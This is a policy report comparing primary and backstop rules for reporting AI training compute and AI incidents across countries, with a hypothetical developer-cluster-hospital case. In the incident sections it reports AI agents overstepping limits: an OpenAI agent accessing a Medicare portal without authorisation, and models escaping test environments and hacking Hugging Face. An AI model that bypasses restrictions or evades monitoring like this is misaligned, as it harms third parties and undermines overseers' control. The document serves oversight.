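# Primary and backstop reporting rules for AI compute and AI incidents across countries

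## What primary and backstop reporting rules do

AI reporting rules require companies to tell a public authority about certain activities, such as training a very large model or building a large computing cluster, and about serious accidents their systems cause. Each rule is made by one country, state or union of states, but the companies, computers and customers are often spread across several. A primary reporting rule names the authority that should normally receive the report. A backstop reporting rule lets another authority demand the report if the first has no reporting rule, doesn't share the reports it receives, or doesn't enforce its rule.

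### One model in four countries

In a hypothetical case, a developer headquartered in Country A trains one model partly on a cluster in Country B and partly on a cluster in Country C. A different local company owns each cluster. The developer then sells access to the model in Country D. Some months later, a hospital in Country D connects an agent built on the model to its records system. The agent locks the staff out, and patients come to harm.

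If no country has a reporting rule, the developer knows everything about the training run, each of the two cluster owners knows something about its own half, and the four governments know only what the developer chooses to tell them. This was normal until recently. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes governments learning of new frontier models from public announcements, or earlier if a company volunteered the news.

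For the accident, the order is reversed. The hospital learns of it first, though it may not know whether the fault lies in the model, the agent software or its own settings. The developer may learn of it late or never. The authorities in A have the most power over the developer but are the furthest from the harm.

Something close to this happened in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to the Czech trade article *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* (Computertrends). OpenAI said that it learned of the access only in August, that the access was unintentional, and that its own review found no access to patient records. The Australian government made the incident public in September. No rule required OpenAI to disclose it. Information Age's *Inside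 OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts, also describes delays within the Australian government.

Many countries are in D's position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no frontier developer and so must govern models built elsewhere. Ten have no incident-reporting duty of their own. Outside the EU, none has a binding rule in force that requires a model's developer to report serious AI incidents.

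### What the reports contain and why governments want them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Cluster capacity is the number of operations that a connected group of chips can perform each second. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster. A cluster at the capacity threshold, running at full capacity, would reach the training threshold in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. At 34 percent utilisation, the rate that *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) assumes in an example, it would take about 34 days.

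The A to D case shows why a regulator might need both numbers. Suppose the developer uses 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in B and the same again in C. The run totals 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is over the old American threshold, but each cluster owner sees only half of the run, so only the developer knows that it crosses the threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want the owners to estimate the rate of use as well as the total, because an unusually high rate can reveal a large run that someone has divided among several suppliers.

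Those owners are compute providers, meaning companies that run data centres and supply computing power to AI developers or to their own AI teams. The definition needs to cover in-house supply because a company could otherwise escape a rule by calling its use internal. A developer is the company that trains the model, and one company can be both a developer and a compute provider. European law calls the developer a "provider", which is easy to confuse with "compute provider".

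Compute reports give a government notice before a model exists. People often discover what a model can do only after its training, or even after its release, so regulators use the size of the training run as an early, rough sign of what the model will be able to do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that knowing where the chips are and who owns them reveals little about how anyone is using them. The paper also says that compute is a decent proxy for risk in general-purpose frontier systems but a weaker one for some narrow capabilities. From a report on the run in B and C, A would learn that a powerful model was on its way, but nobody would have learned about a hospital in D.

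Governments need incident reports for that. A reportable incident is an event that a particular law or code requires someone to report, and the definitions differ enough that the hospital accident could qualify in one country but not in another. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason for collecting such reports, which is that tests before release cannot anticipate every failure, and a record of real failures helps investigators find causes and prevent a repeat. The paper also stresses that no single company sees all the signs of harm. In one analysis it cites, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

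A developer may see its model give dangerous help but never see the result, because the harm takes place outside the developer's systems, as *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) observes. The hospital in D sees the harm but cannot inspect the model. An authority that receives reports from both can combine them.

### The parts of a primary rule and of a backstop

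Schwab and colleagues break an incident-reporting duty into four elements: who must receive the report, what event triggers the duty, when the report is due, and what happens if it isn't filed. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any element is missing. The same elements apply well enough to compute reports.

Suppose A has a complete primary rule. Its developers must notify A's AI office before a large training run and report a serious incident within fifteen days of learning of it, or face a fine. D now writes a backstop for incidents, which needs the same four elements plus an activation condition and a switch-off condition. The activation condition brings the backstop into force, for instance if A has no reporting duty or has not agreed to share reports with D. The switch-off condition suspends or ends the backstop, for instance once D has received a valid copy of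 the report from A.

How well D's backstop works depends partly on how A drafted its rule. If A's law only requires developers to report "without undue delay", D will struggle to identify the day a developer missed the deadline, and any condition that depends on a missed deadline will be open to dispute.

A primary rule with a deadline and a penalty can also fail to produce a report. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the hack. Governor Newsom had vetoed a broader bill before signing SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI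 calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI then asked for an amendment requiring monitoring for serious incidents while a model is still in training or evaluation.

So D needs to know more than whether A has a rule. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separately assesses whether an official reporting channel exists, whether anyone has a legal duty to use it, whether formal arrangements exist for passing information on to other institutions or the public, and whether officials have published records of incidents they received or handled. A could meet the first two criteria without D learning about anything reported there.

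D must also determine whether the failure is one developer's or systemic. If A collects reports from every developer but one, that developer is at fault and D can pursue only that developer. If A persistently collects nothing, or never shares what it has, a backstop may have to cover every developer in A.

### Parallel duties, equivalence and preemption

Three other arrangements also deal with overlapping authorities, and people easily mistake them for a backstop.

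Under parallel duties, A, B, C and D each require a report on the training run from any company within their jurisdiction, regardless of what the others have received. If the developer files a full report in A and A sends D a copy, the developer must still file its own report in D, whereas under a backstop rule the copy would be enough. Parallel duties have the advantage that D does not depend on A's diligence, but they also create conflicts. Heim and colleagues note that global compute providers already face contradictory demands from the country where a data centre stands and the country where its owner is based. For example, B might forbid the cluster owner to send abroad the customer records that A requires.

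Equivalence is a formal decision to accept compliance with another authority's rule as compliance with one's own. D would study A's law and declare that a report in A satisfies the duty in D. The result resembles an inactive backstop, but the defaults are opposite. Under equivalence the developer must report to D until D decides otherwise, while under a backstop it doesn't have to report to D until the activation condition is met. If D's officials never assess A's law, D will receive unnecessary reports under equivalence, but no reports at all under a backstop that depends on the same assessment.

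Heim and colleagues propose a form of equivalence. To ease privacy disputes with allies, the United States could let compute providers report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, provided the two governments exchange some of the information. In the A to D case, the cluster owner in B would report its foreign customer to A, and B would rely on A to pass the information back. If A stops sharing, B gets no information, because it has given up its own report. B can then revoke its equivalence decision, but that affects every developer in A. Under a well-drafted backstop, B could ask for only the missing report.

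Preemption works inside a single legal order, where a higher law displaces a lower one. If A is a federation, its national legislature can cancel a reporting duty that one of A's provinces has created. The province then loses its report even if the national agency never collects one, whereas under a backstop rule the provincial duty would apply in that case. Preemption is unavailable between A and D because no legislature has authority over both. If B and C both belonged to the European Union, an EU law could decide which office receives a report. The EU did something similar in 2026, when it told a defined class of developers to report incidents directly to the European AI Office rather than through member states.

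### Two errors that pull against each other

A layered design tries to limit two errors: reports that no authority receives and repeated demands for the same report.

The first error is more obviously serious, because if nobody hears of the hospital accident, the next hospital connects the same agent. The second does more harm than adding paperwork. Each extra copy of a compute report gives another government commercially and strategically sensitive information, and Heim and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to misuse whatever access an oversight scheme gives them. Duplicate accident reports can also distort the record, since two authorities with different forms may enter one accident as two.

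Invented figures show why trying to reduce one error can increase the other. In a given year, twenty reportable incidents in D involve models from A. D's hospitals and police tell D's authority about all twenty, but only the developers can supply the technical accounts. A receives eighteen of the twenty accounts. It is willing to share but slow, and has confirmed fifteen to D after ten days and seventeen after thirty.

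If D's backstop takes effect after ten days without confirmation, D makes five demands, of which two recover missing reports and three are duplicates. If D waits thirty days, it makes three demands and only one is a duplicate, but it recovers the two missing reports almost three weeks later. D could instead act only on a finding of systemic failure. Because A collects nine reports in ten, D would find no such failure and make no demands, which would avoid duplicates but leave the two reports missing.

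The conflict remains however long the waiting period is, because D cannot tell a late confirmation from a missing report. Better information does ease it. If A gave each developer a receipt on the day of filing, and the developer could show it to D, D could immediately rule out eighteen cases and pursue the other two. Missing compute reports are harder to detect, because D may not know that a training run took place in B and C, whereas a hospital accident leaves witnesses in D.

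A second report can be useful when it comes from a different source, because it provides a check on the first. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), existing compute rules rely on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that companies have disclosed every relevant run. If the developer tells A that its run used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations while the cluster owners' figures add up to 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, A learns of a discrepancy that no single report would have shown. The duplication worth limiting is repeated demands for the same facts from the same company.

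### How much of this exists

Other fields already use the full layered design, but AI law has only parts of it. The clearest example is the global minimum tax on large companies. Two rules apply first to the top-up tax, and *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (2024) describes a third, the undertaxed profits rule, as a "backstop" that lets other countries collect the tax through a group's local affiliates when neither of those applies. The International Health Regulations are a looser parallel in public health. They allow the World Health Organization to consider reports from sources other than the country concerned and ask that country to verify them.

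California and the EU impose primary duties to report AI incidents, each to a named recipient. The 2023 US order called for US compute providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, so that a government other than the developer's own would learn of the run. This was a parallel duty rather than a backstop, because it did not depend on whether the customer's own government already had the information. No AI law appears to set out a cross-border sequence that specifies who receives the first report, what failure activates a second duty to report, and what fact ends that second duty.

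Australia may be the next country to face the choice. In November 2026 its government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare breach. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials consider time-bound reporting, but it creates no duty and sets no start date. This account is probably more accurate than that of Computertrends, which presented the package as an obligation to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents immediately. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting of breaches by their agents.

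## Deciding what computing power must be reported and by whom

A rule about computing power can require a report on a training run, a cluster or a customer who rents a cluster. The drafter must also decide when the report is due and who files it. These decisions constrain one another because a company can report only what it knows by the due date.

### Training runs, clusters and customers

The developer is the natural source for a report on a training run because it knows what the run is for, how large it will be and which sites it will use. An authority learns the most about the coming model from this report, but it has to trust the developer's own count of computing power, and it learns nothing about a developer that does not report.

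In a cluster report, the owner of the machines states their location and capacity. Large data centres are hard to hide, so officials can check the report against building permits or power contracts, or visit the site. But the report doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or answering chatbot queries.

In a customer report, a compute provider names a company that has rented a large amount of capacity. The report can reveal a developer that filed nothing itself. It omits chips the developer owns unless the rule covers in-house supply, and it includes only the part of a run done on that provider's machines.

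A report filed before a training run gives officials time to ask about security or arrange tests, but it describes a plan that may change. A report filed afterwards contains measured figures, but by then the model already exists. Reports during the run are useful mainly when a project uses more computing power than estimated. Compute providers can report more after the run than before it, because at first they know only what the customer has reserved, while their billing records later show how many chips the customer had and for how long. An estimate from the developer before the run and records from the provider afterwards therefore cover more together than either does alone, and officials can check the estimate against the records.

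### The European notification duty

The EU AI Act requires developers to report training compute. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, creates a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission without delay. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the deadline is two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will.

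The time limit for giving notice can therefore start before training does. Developers allocate chips well in advance, so the European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), asks them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run, the main run that builds a model's general abilities. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer has at most two weeks to give notice. If it doesn't, the developer should keep monitoring its use of compute throughout the model's life. The notice can be short, but it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it.

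The count includes fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) and the computation used to generate non-public training data, even data the developer later discards. It can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score a model's answers. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent of the reported estimate, so a developer that reports 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> and still be within the allowed error. A drafter who wanted to guarantee notice of every model above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have to set the reporting threshold at about 7.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

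According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can dispute the presumption by arguing in its notice that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the extra duties end only when the Commission tells the developer that it agrees. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class, and it can fine a developer that fails to give a required notice.

The duty depends on where the developer sells the model, not where the chips are. If D were the European Union, the developer in A would have to notify the Commission about the run in B and C even though no part of it took place in D. The duty mostly doesn't cover models that never reach the European market, although the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model to provide a service to others. Cluster owners have no corresponding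 duty.

These obligations have applied since August 2025. The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Amendments that entered into force a week earlier postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but did not suspend or delay the duties on general-purpose models, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

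The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is more likely to change than the duty to report. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to spare local firms. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, however, the Commission had still not committed to a change, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months. The Commission can amend the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Another country that wants its rule to match the European one would do better to refer to the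 threshold in force under Article 51 than to copy the number.

### The American proposal and the Korean threshold

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring reports on computing clusters as well as models. The proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) kept the 2023 executive order's thresholds of 10<sup>26</sup> operations for a training run and a theoretical peak of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for a cluster. Machines counted as one cluster only if data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them. The department planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, with a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

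Each quarter, companies would have emailed the department a notice listing what they planned for the following six months. A notice due on 15 April would have covered plans up to 15 October. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

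Quarterly reporting suits projects with long planning periods better than quick decisions. If a developer decided on 16 April to start a 90-day run on 20 April, its first notice would be due on 15 July, the 87th day of training, and its answers to the department's questions could arrive after the run had ended. The European deadline of two weeks would require notice much sooner.

The reporting burden would have been small. The department estimated that zero to fifteen companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 333 hours each if fifteen companies shared the work equally.

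The proposal rested on the 2023 executive order, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed". No final rule appears to have followed, so nobody has to file reports under it. The department did collect some of the same information once, through a mandatory survey sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as likely developers. Its legal authority for both the proposal and the survey came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about American industry for national defence. Revoking the order withdrew the instruction to collect these reports but did not amend the act.

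South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, also uses cumulative training compute. Its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and adds criteria about the system's technology and risks. A company whose system meets them must assess and reduce risks over the system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. These results describe safety work, so they are less useful for learning about a training run before it begins. California's SB 53 also uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations to define the models it covers, and it does not require advance notice of a training run.

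### One training run on two clusters

The usual way to estimate training compute from hardware is to multiply four numbers. The European Commission gives the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak the chips achieve.

Suppose the developer in the A to D case uses 50,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so the run takes about 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Sixty percent of the chips are in B and forty percent in C.

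| | B | C | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Peak capacity (FLOP per second) | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Rented capacity over 90 days (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

If B and C each required reports of runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations on their own territory, neither would receive a report, even though the whole run is more than 1.5 times the threshold.

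The proposed American cluster threshold would not have helped, because all 50,000 chips together have only half the peak capacity it required. Even a single building containing all of them would have gone unreported. Yet at 40 percent utilisation, the chips pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 58 days. A developer willing to wait can always train a larger model on a smaller cluster, so a capacity threshold cannot replace a threshold on training runs. Under the networking condition, B's and C's machines would also count as two clusters unless a fast enough link joined them, even while they trained one model.

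A lower threshold for each site makes it harder to avoid reporting by splitting a run. If B and C required reports at 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, both would receive reports on their share of this run, and the developer would need at least sixteen sites of equal size to stay below the threshold everywhere. However, a lower threshold would also produce more reports about smaller projects of no interest, and it helps only in countries that adopt it.

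The more direct solution is to count the whole run, wherever it happens and whichever company in the group conducts it. The American proposal did this only in part, since it applied to companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. If A were the United States, the developer would have had to report a run that it conducted itself in B and C. But a subsidiary incorporated in B is not a branch, so the definition didn't cover it unless it was located in the United States. The developer could have had that subsidiary conduct the larger share of the run and argued that its own training run used only 6.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

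A developer can also divide a project by time. The American threshold applied to a "training run", which the proposal defined as any process by which a model learns from data. If a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for pre-training and later 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but whether any single run exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> is debatable. The European approach avoids this question because it adds up all the compute used for one model. It treats later development as part of the same model if it is done by the developer or on the developer's behalf. It also counts the compute used for any existing models whose weights the developer merges into the new one, so a developer could not escape the threshold by training two halves separately and combining them.

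A new rule could combine these elements by requiring the developer to count every operation that contributes to a model, whether the developer, an affiliate or someone acting for them performs it, and at any site or stage. The developer would report one total and list each site with its share. Which authority should receive that report first is a separate decision.

Even under a whole-run rule, notice can arrive later than the drafters expect. Fifty thousand chips pass the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> on the sixth day of training. If the developer completes its estimate the day before training begins and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the model will already have passed the threshold by the time the Commission is notified. A country that wants to act before training starts should require notice a fixed period before the start date, such as thirty days.

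### Identifying large customers

A report on a whole run depends on the developer being willing to file it. Heim and colleagues therefore propose that compute providers identify the customers behind very large workloads, keep records of their use and report them to the government, much as banks must know who their account holders are. The revoked executive order contained a narrower version for foreign customers of American providers.

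In the A to D case, the cluster owner in B would identify the customer and the company that ultimately controls it. It would record how many chips the customer rented, of what type and for how long, and file a report once the total passed a threshold. The owner in C would do the same. Neither needs to inspect the customer's data or code, since the information comes from contracts and bills.

The threshold for such a report should use a quantity the provider knows. Training compute is a poor choice, because utilisation depends on the customer's software and the provider may only be able to estimate it. Rented capacity, meaning the number of operations the chips could have performed at their peak, requires no estimate. Measured this way, the shares in B and C are 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> (last row of the table), so both owners would report at a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>,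 although neither site performed that much training. The same threshold would also cover any customer that rented 20,000 such chips for 58 days to run an existing model or simulate the weather. Officials would have to identify these cases by asking the customer, which is manageable for dozens of customers but much harder for thousands.

Reports from two countries are of little use if nobody connects them. The contract in B may name one subsidiary and the contract in C another. Each report should therefore name the parent company and, if the developer has already notified an authority, include a reference number for the run. Authorities would have an obvious reason to question a large customer without a number.

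Resellers create another gap. If an intermediary rents chips from the owner in B and sublets them to the developer, the owner knows only who the intermediary is. The rule must require the intermediary to identify its customer, or require the owner to refuse large orders from intermediaries that won't. A developer that owns its clusters is a harder problem because no independent company can confirm its figures. Extending the duty to in-house supply would produce a second report, but the developer would file both.

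### What training compute misses

Even an accurate figure for training compute says less about a model than it once did, and more about some models than others.

Fine-tuning lets one company add abilities to a model that another company trained. The European Commission treats the company that fine-tunes as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the A to D case, a third is about 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A company in D could use 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to modify it, five times the amount that triggers the presumption for a new model, and stay below that threshold. The Commission chose a high figure to exempt the many firms that make small changes, which is probably right for most of them. The American proposal counted fine-tuning as training, but a modification considered as a separate run would still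 have needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to require a report.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a wider gap. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer must count the computation used to generate non-public training data, but not the computation used to train the larger model. A distilled model can therefore fall below 10<sup>25</sup> even when the larger model is far above it. The Commission can still place the distilled model in the systemic-risk class by decision if it learns of the model in some other way.

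Distributed training over slow connections mainly undermines cluster thresholds. If developers can spread one run across many small sites, cluster definitions that require fast networking will miss more and more of the capacity in use. A rule that counts the whole run still works in principle, but officials will find it harder to check the developer's figures when the records are spread across many providers.

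Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective, because developers can reach the same level of ability with less compute. If the compute needed halved each year, for example, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and a rule with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> would no longer cover it. Budgets are also growing, so more models cross the existing European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> each year. That threshold may therefore cover too many models, as some complain, and still miss dangerous abilities that become available below it. Raising it would reduce the first problem but worsen the second.

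The count excludes almost all inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it. Some systems give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, so a developer can improve performance after training by using more computing power. The 50,000 chips can perform as many operations in the 90 days after the run as they did during it, but those operations count only if they produce training data. Cluster and customer reports do cover this capacity, which is a reason to keep them even where developers report every run.

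### Capability as the alternative trigger

Critics argue that a model's capabilities should trigger the report, since those are what governments care about. A compute threshold can impose duties on a large but harmless model and miss a small but dangerous one. The European Commission itself describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for capabilities. Its guidelines give the example of a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP that can do little except transcribe speech, even though that is ten times the compute that normally indicates a general-purpose model.

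European law already partly reflects the critics' view. Its legal test is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and compute only creates a presumption that they do. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption should submit benchmark results, or forecasts if the model isn't finished.

The case for using compute is still that a developer can calculate 1.56 × 10<sup>26</sup> from its chip order before the run begins. Forecasts of ability narrow this advantage, but an outsider can check a number of chips much more easily than a forecast. A developer can also influence the result of a capability test more, by choosing the tests and how much effort to put into them. The European standard moves whenever a rival releases a better model, so a developer relying on it alone could not be sure, months ahead, whether its model would qualify.

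This is a strong argument for using compute to trigger the first notice, but a weak one for using it to decide everything that follows, because test results are better evidence of which safeguards a model needs once it exists. A backstop authority has another reason to want the compute figure. B can learn how much capacity a customer rented from the cluster owner on its territory, but until the model is released, only the developer or A can tell B what the model can do.

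## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported and how fast

A rule on training compute can use a figure that the developer calculates in advance, but an incident rule has to describe events that haven't happened yet. The description must be clear enough for a company to recognise such an event while still trying to contain the damage. The drafter must also decide how long the company has to report and what it risks if it doesn't.

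### What fails when an element is missing

Schwab and colleagues name four elements of a reporting duty: the addressee, the trigger, the period and the consequence. The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, has all four. A company must report a breach of personal data to a named supervisory authority within 72 hours or risk a fine. Most AI rules lack at least one of these elements.

If a reporting duty doesn't specify who must receive the report, the company decides whom to tell, and it might publish a blog post or inform only its customers. Some governments have announced an incident database or reporting channel but haven't set it up, so a hospital that wanted to report an incident there would have nowhere to send its report. Even when a designated recipient exists, the reports may not reach other countries. SB 53, as CounselStack reproduces it, provides for California officials to pass incident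 reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it lists no foreign authority.

Two of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found call for reporting procedures but never specify what should trigger them. A developer could comply by writing the procedure and training its staff, without ever filing a report.

If a reporting duty has no deadline, a regulator could still fine a developer that kept quiet for a year, but it would struggle to prove that three weeks was too long. Schwab and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that nobody can breach such a duty.

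The reporting period also needs a starting point. Suppose the hospital accident in D happens on 1 March and the hospital tells the developer on 20 March. A fifteen-day period that starts with the accident ends on 16 March, before the developer knows about it, while one that starts when the developer learns of the accident ends on 4 April. The second rule is fairer, but it gives the developer a reason not to look for incidents. Starting the period when the developer knew or should have known of the accident can reduce that problem.

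Without penalties, compliance with reporting rules depends on developers' goodwill. In California, the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large frontier developers that break SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

### Eight rules compared

Under the EU AI Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to certain kinds of harm. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which has four categories. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition. New York adopted California's wording by amendment. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the RAISE Act tied reporting to much greater harm, such as death or serious injury to at least 100 people.

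A 2023 Chinese regulation requires AI service providers to give users a channel for complaints and to report "illegal content", rather than accidents, to the government (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*). India's national cyber-incident agency, CERT-In, has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report within six hours.

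| Rule | Who reports | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
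| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Developers that signed the code | Serious incident | Staged deadlines |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Access to or theft of model weights that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or bodily injury; certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
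| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | Set separately from California's |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Same definition as California | Set separately from California's |
| China, 2023 generative AI regulation | AI service providers | Illegal content | None stated |
| India, CERT-In guidance | Organisations subject to CERT-In's reporting rules | Cyber incidents, including AI-assisted exploitation of vulnerabilities | 6 hours |

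The deadlines in the table are less comparable than they look. Article 73 may produce few reports for now because it covers high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the main rules for those systems in 2026. The Code of Practice turns Article 55's vague "without undue delay" into a schedule, but only for developers that signed it. California's fifteen-day report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, while its 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate to the danger.

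Suppose the lockout at the hospital in D seriously injures three patients but kills nobody. This is a serious incident under the European definition because it harmed people's health. If D were in the EU, the developer would have to report it under Article 55 without undue delay. For a high-risk system, Article 73 would set a limit of ten days if a patient died, and two days if the lockout seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

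Under California's definition, it is less clear whether the developer would have to report the incident. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage, so three injuries fall far short. The developer would have to report only if it had lost control of the model, and it could argue that the agent had used permissions the hospital gave it.

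Both definitions have drawbacks. Gomez and colleagues note that developers have no agreed measure of "serious" harm to health. To decide whether an event infringes fundamental-rights obligations, a developer would first have to list the relevant obligations and work out how a violation of each would appear in its own data. California's numerical thresholds are easy to test but too high to cover, for example, a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users.

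They find a better model in DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. Its thresholds for a major incident include effects on more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, disruption for over 24 hours and effects in at least two member states. A drafter in D could set similar thresholds for hospitals, such as the number of sites affected and the hours without access to records. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, likewise recommend choosing measurable substitutes for legal concepts before an incident, when nobody is under time pressure.

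### Injury, loss of control and near misses

Wei and Heim separate the stages that lead to an accident. A hazard is a flaw or other dangerous condition in a system, such as an agent's ability to change staff passwords without approval. The hazard becomes a risk to outsiders when a hospital connects the agent to its records. If the agent then locks the staff out for ten minutes on a quiet night, the event is a near miss, but if a patient is harmed because nobody can read the records, it is a harm event.

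Loss of control refers to the model's behavior, so it can occur with or without injury. The Hugging Face hack involved no known injury, but it was more than a near miss because the agents broke into another company's systems. Arnold and Llerena examined whether OpenAI had to report it. Three of California's four categories require actual harm, including loss of control, which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Only the fourth could apply to the hack. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

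Each condition was debatable. The agents had bypassed restrictions, but they might have been trying everything they could to solve the task rather than hiding anything. The incident happened during a test of hacking ability, though not one designed to elicit deception. The last condition was the hardest to meet, because the link between this hack and a future mass-casualty event was weak. A developer would have to investigate to answer these questions, and Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to start the investigation.

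According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that similar breakouts disclosed by Anthropic and Meta didn't trigger the law either. Officials learned of these events because the companies chose to publish them.

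California has another possible source of information about unreleased models. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries might mention a test that went wrong. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty triggered by a risk assessment can encourage companies to assess less, unless the law sets a minimum standard for assessments.

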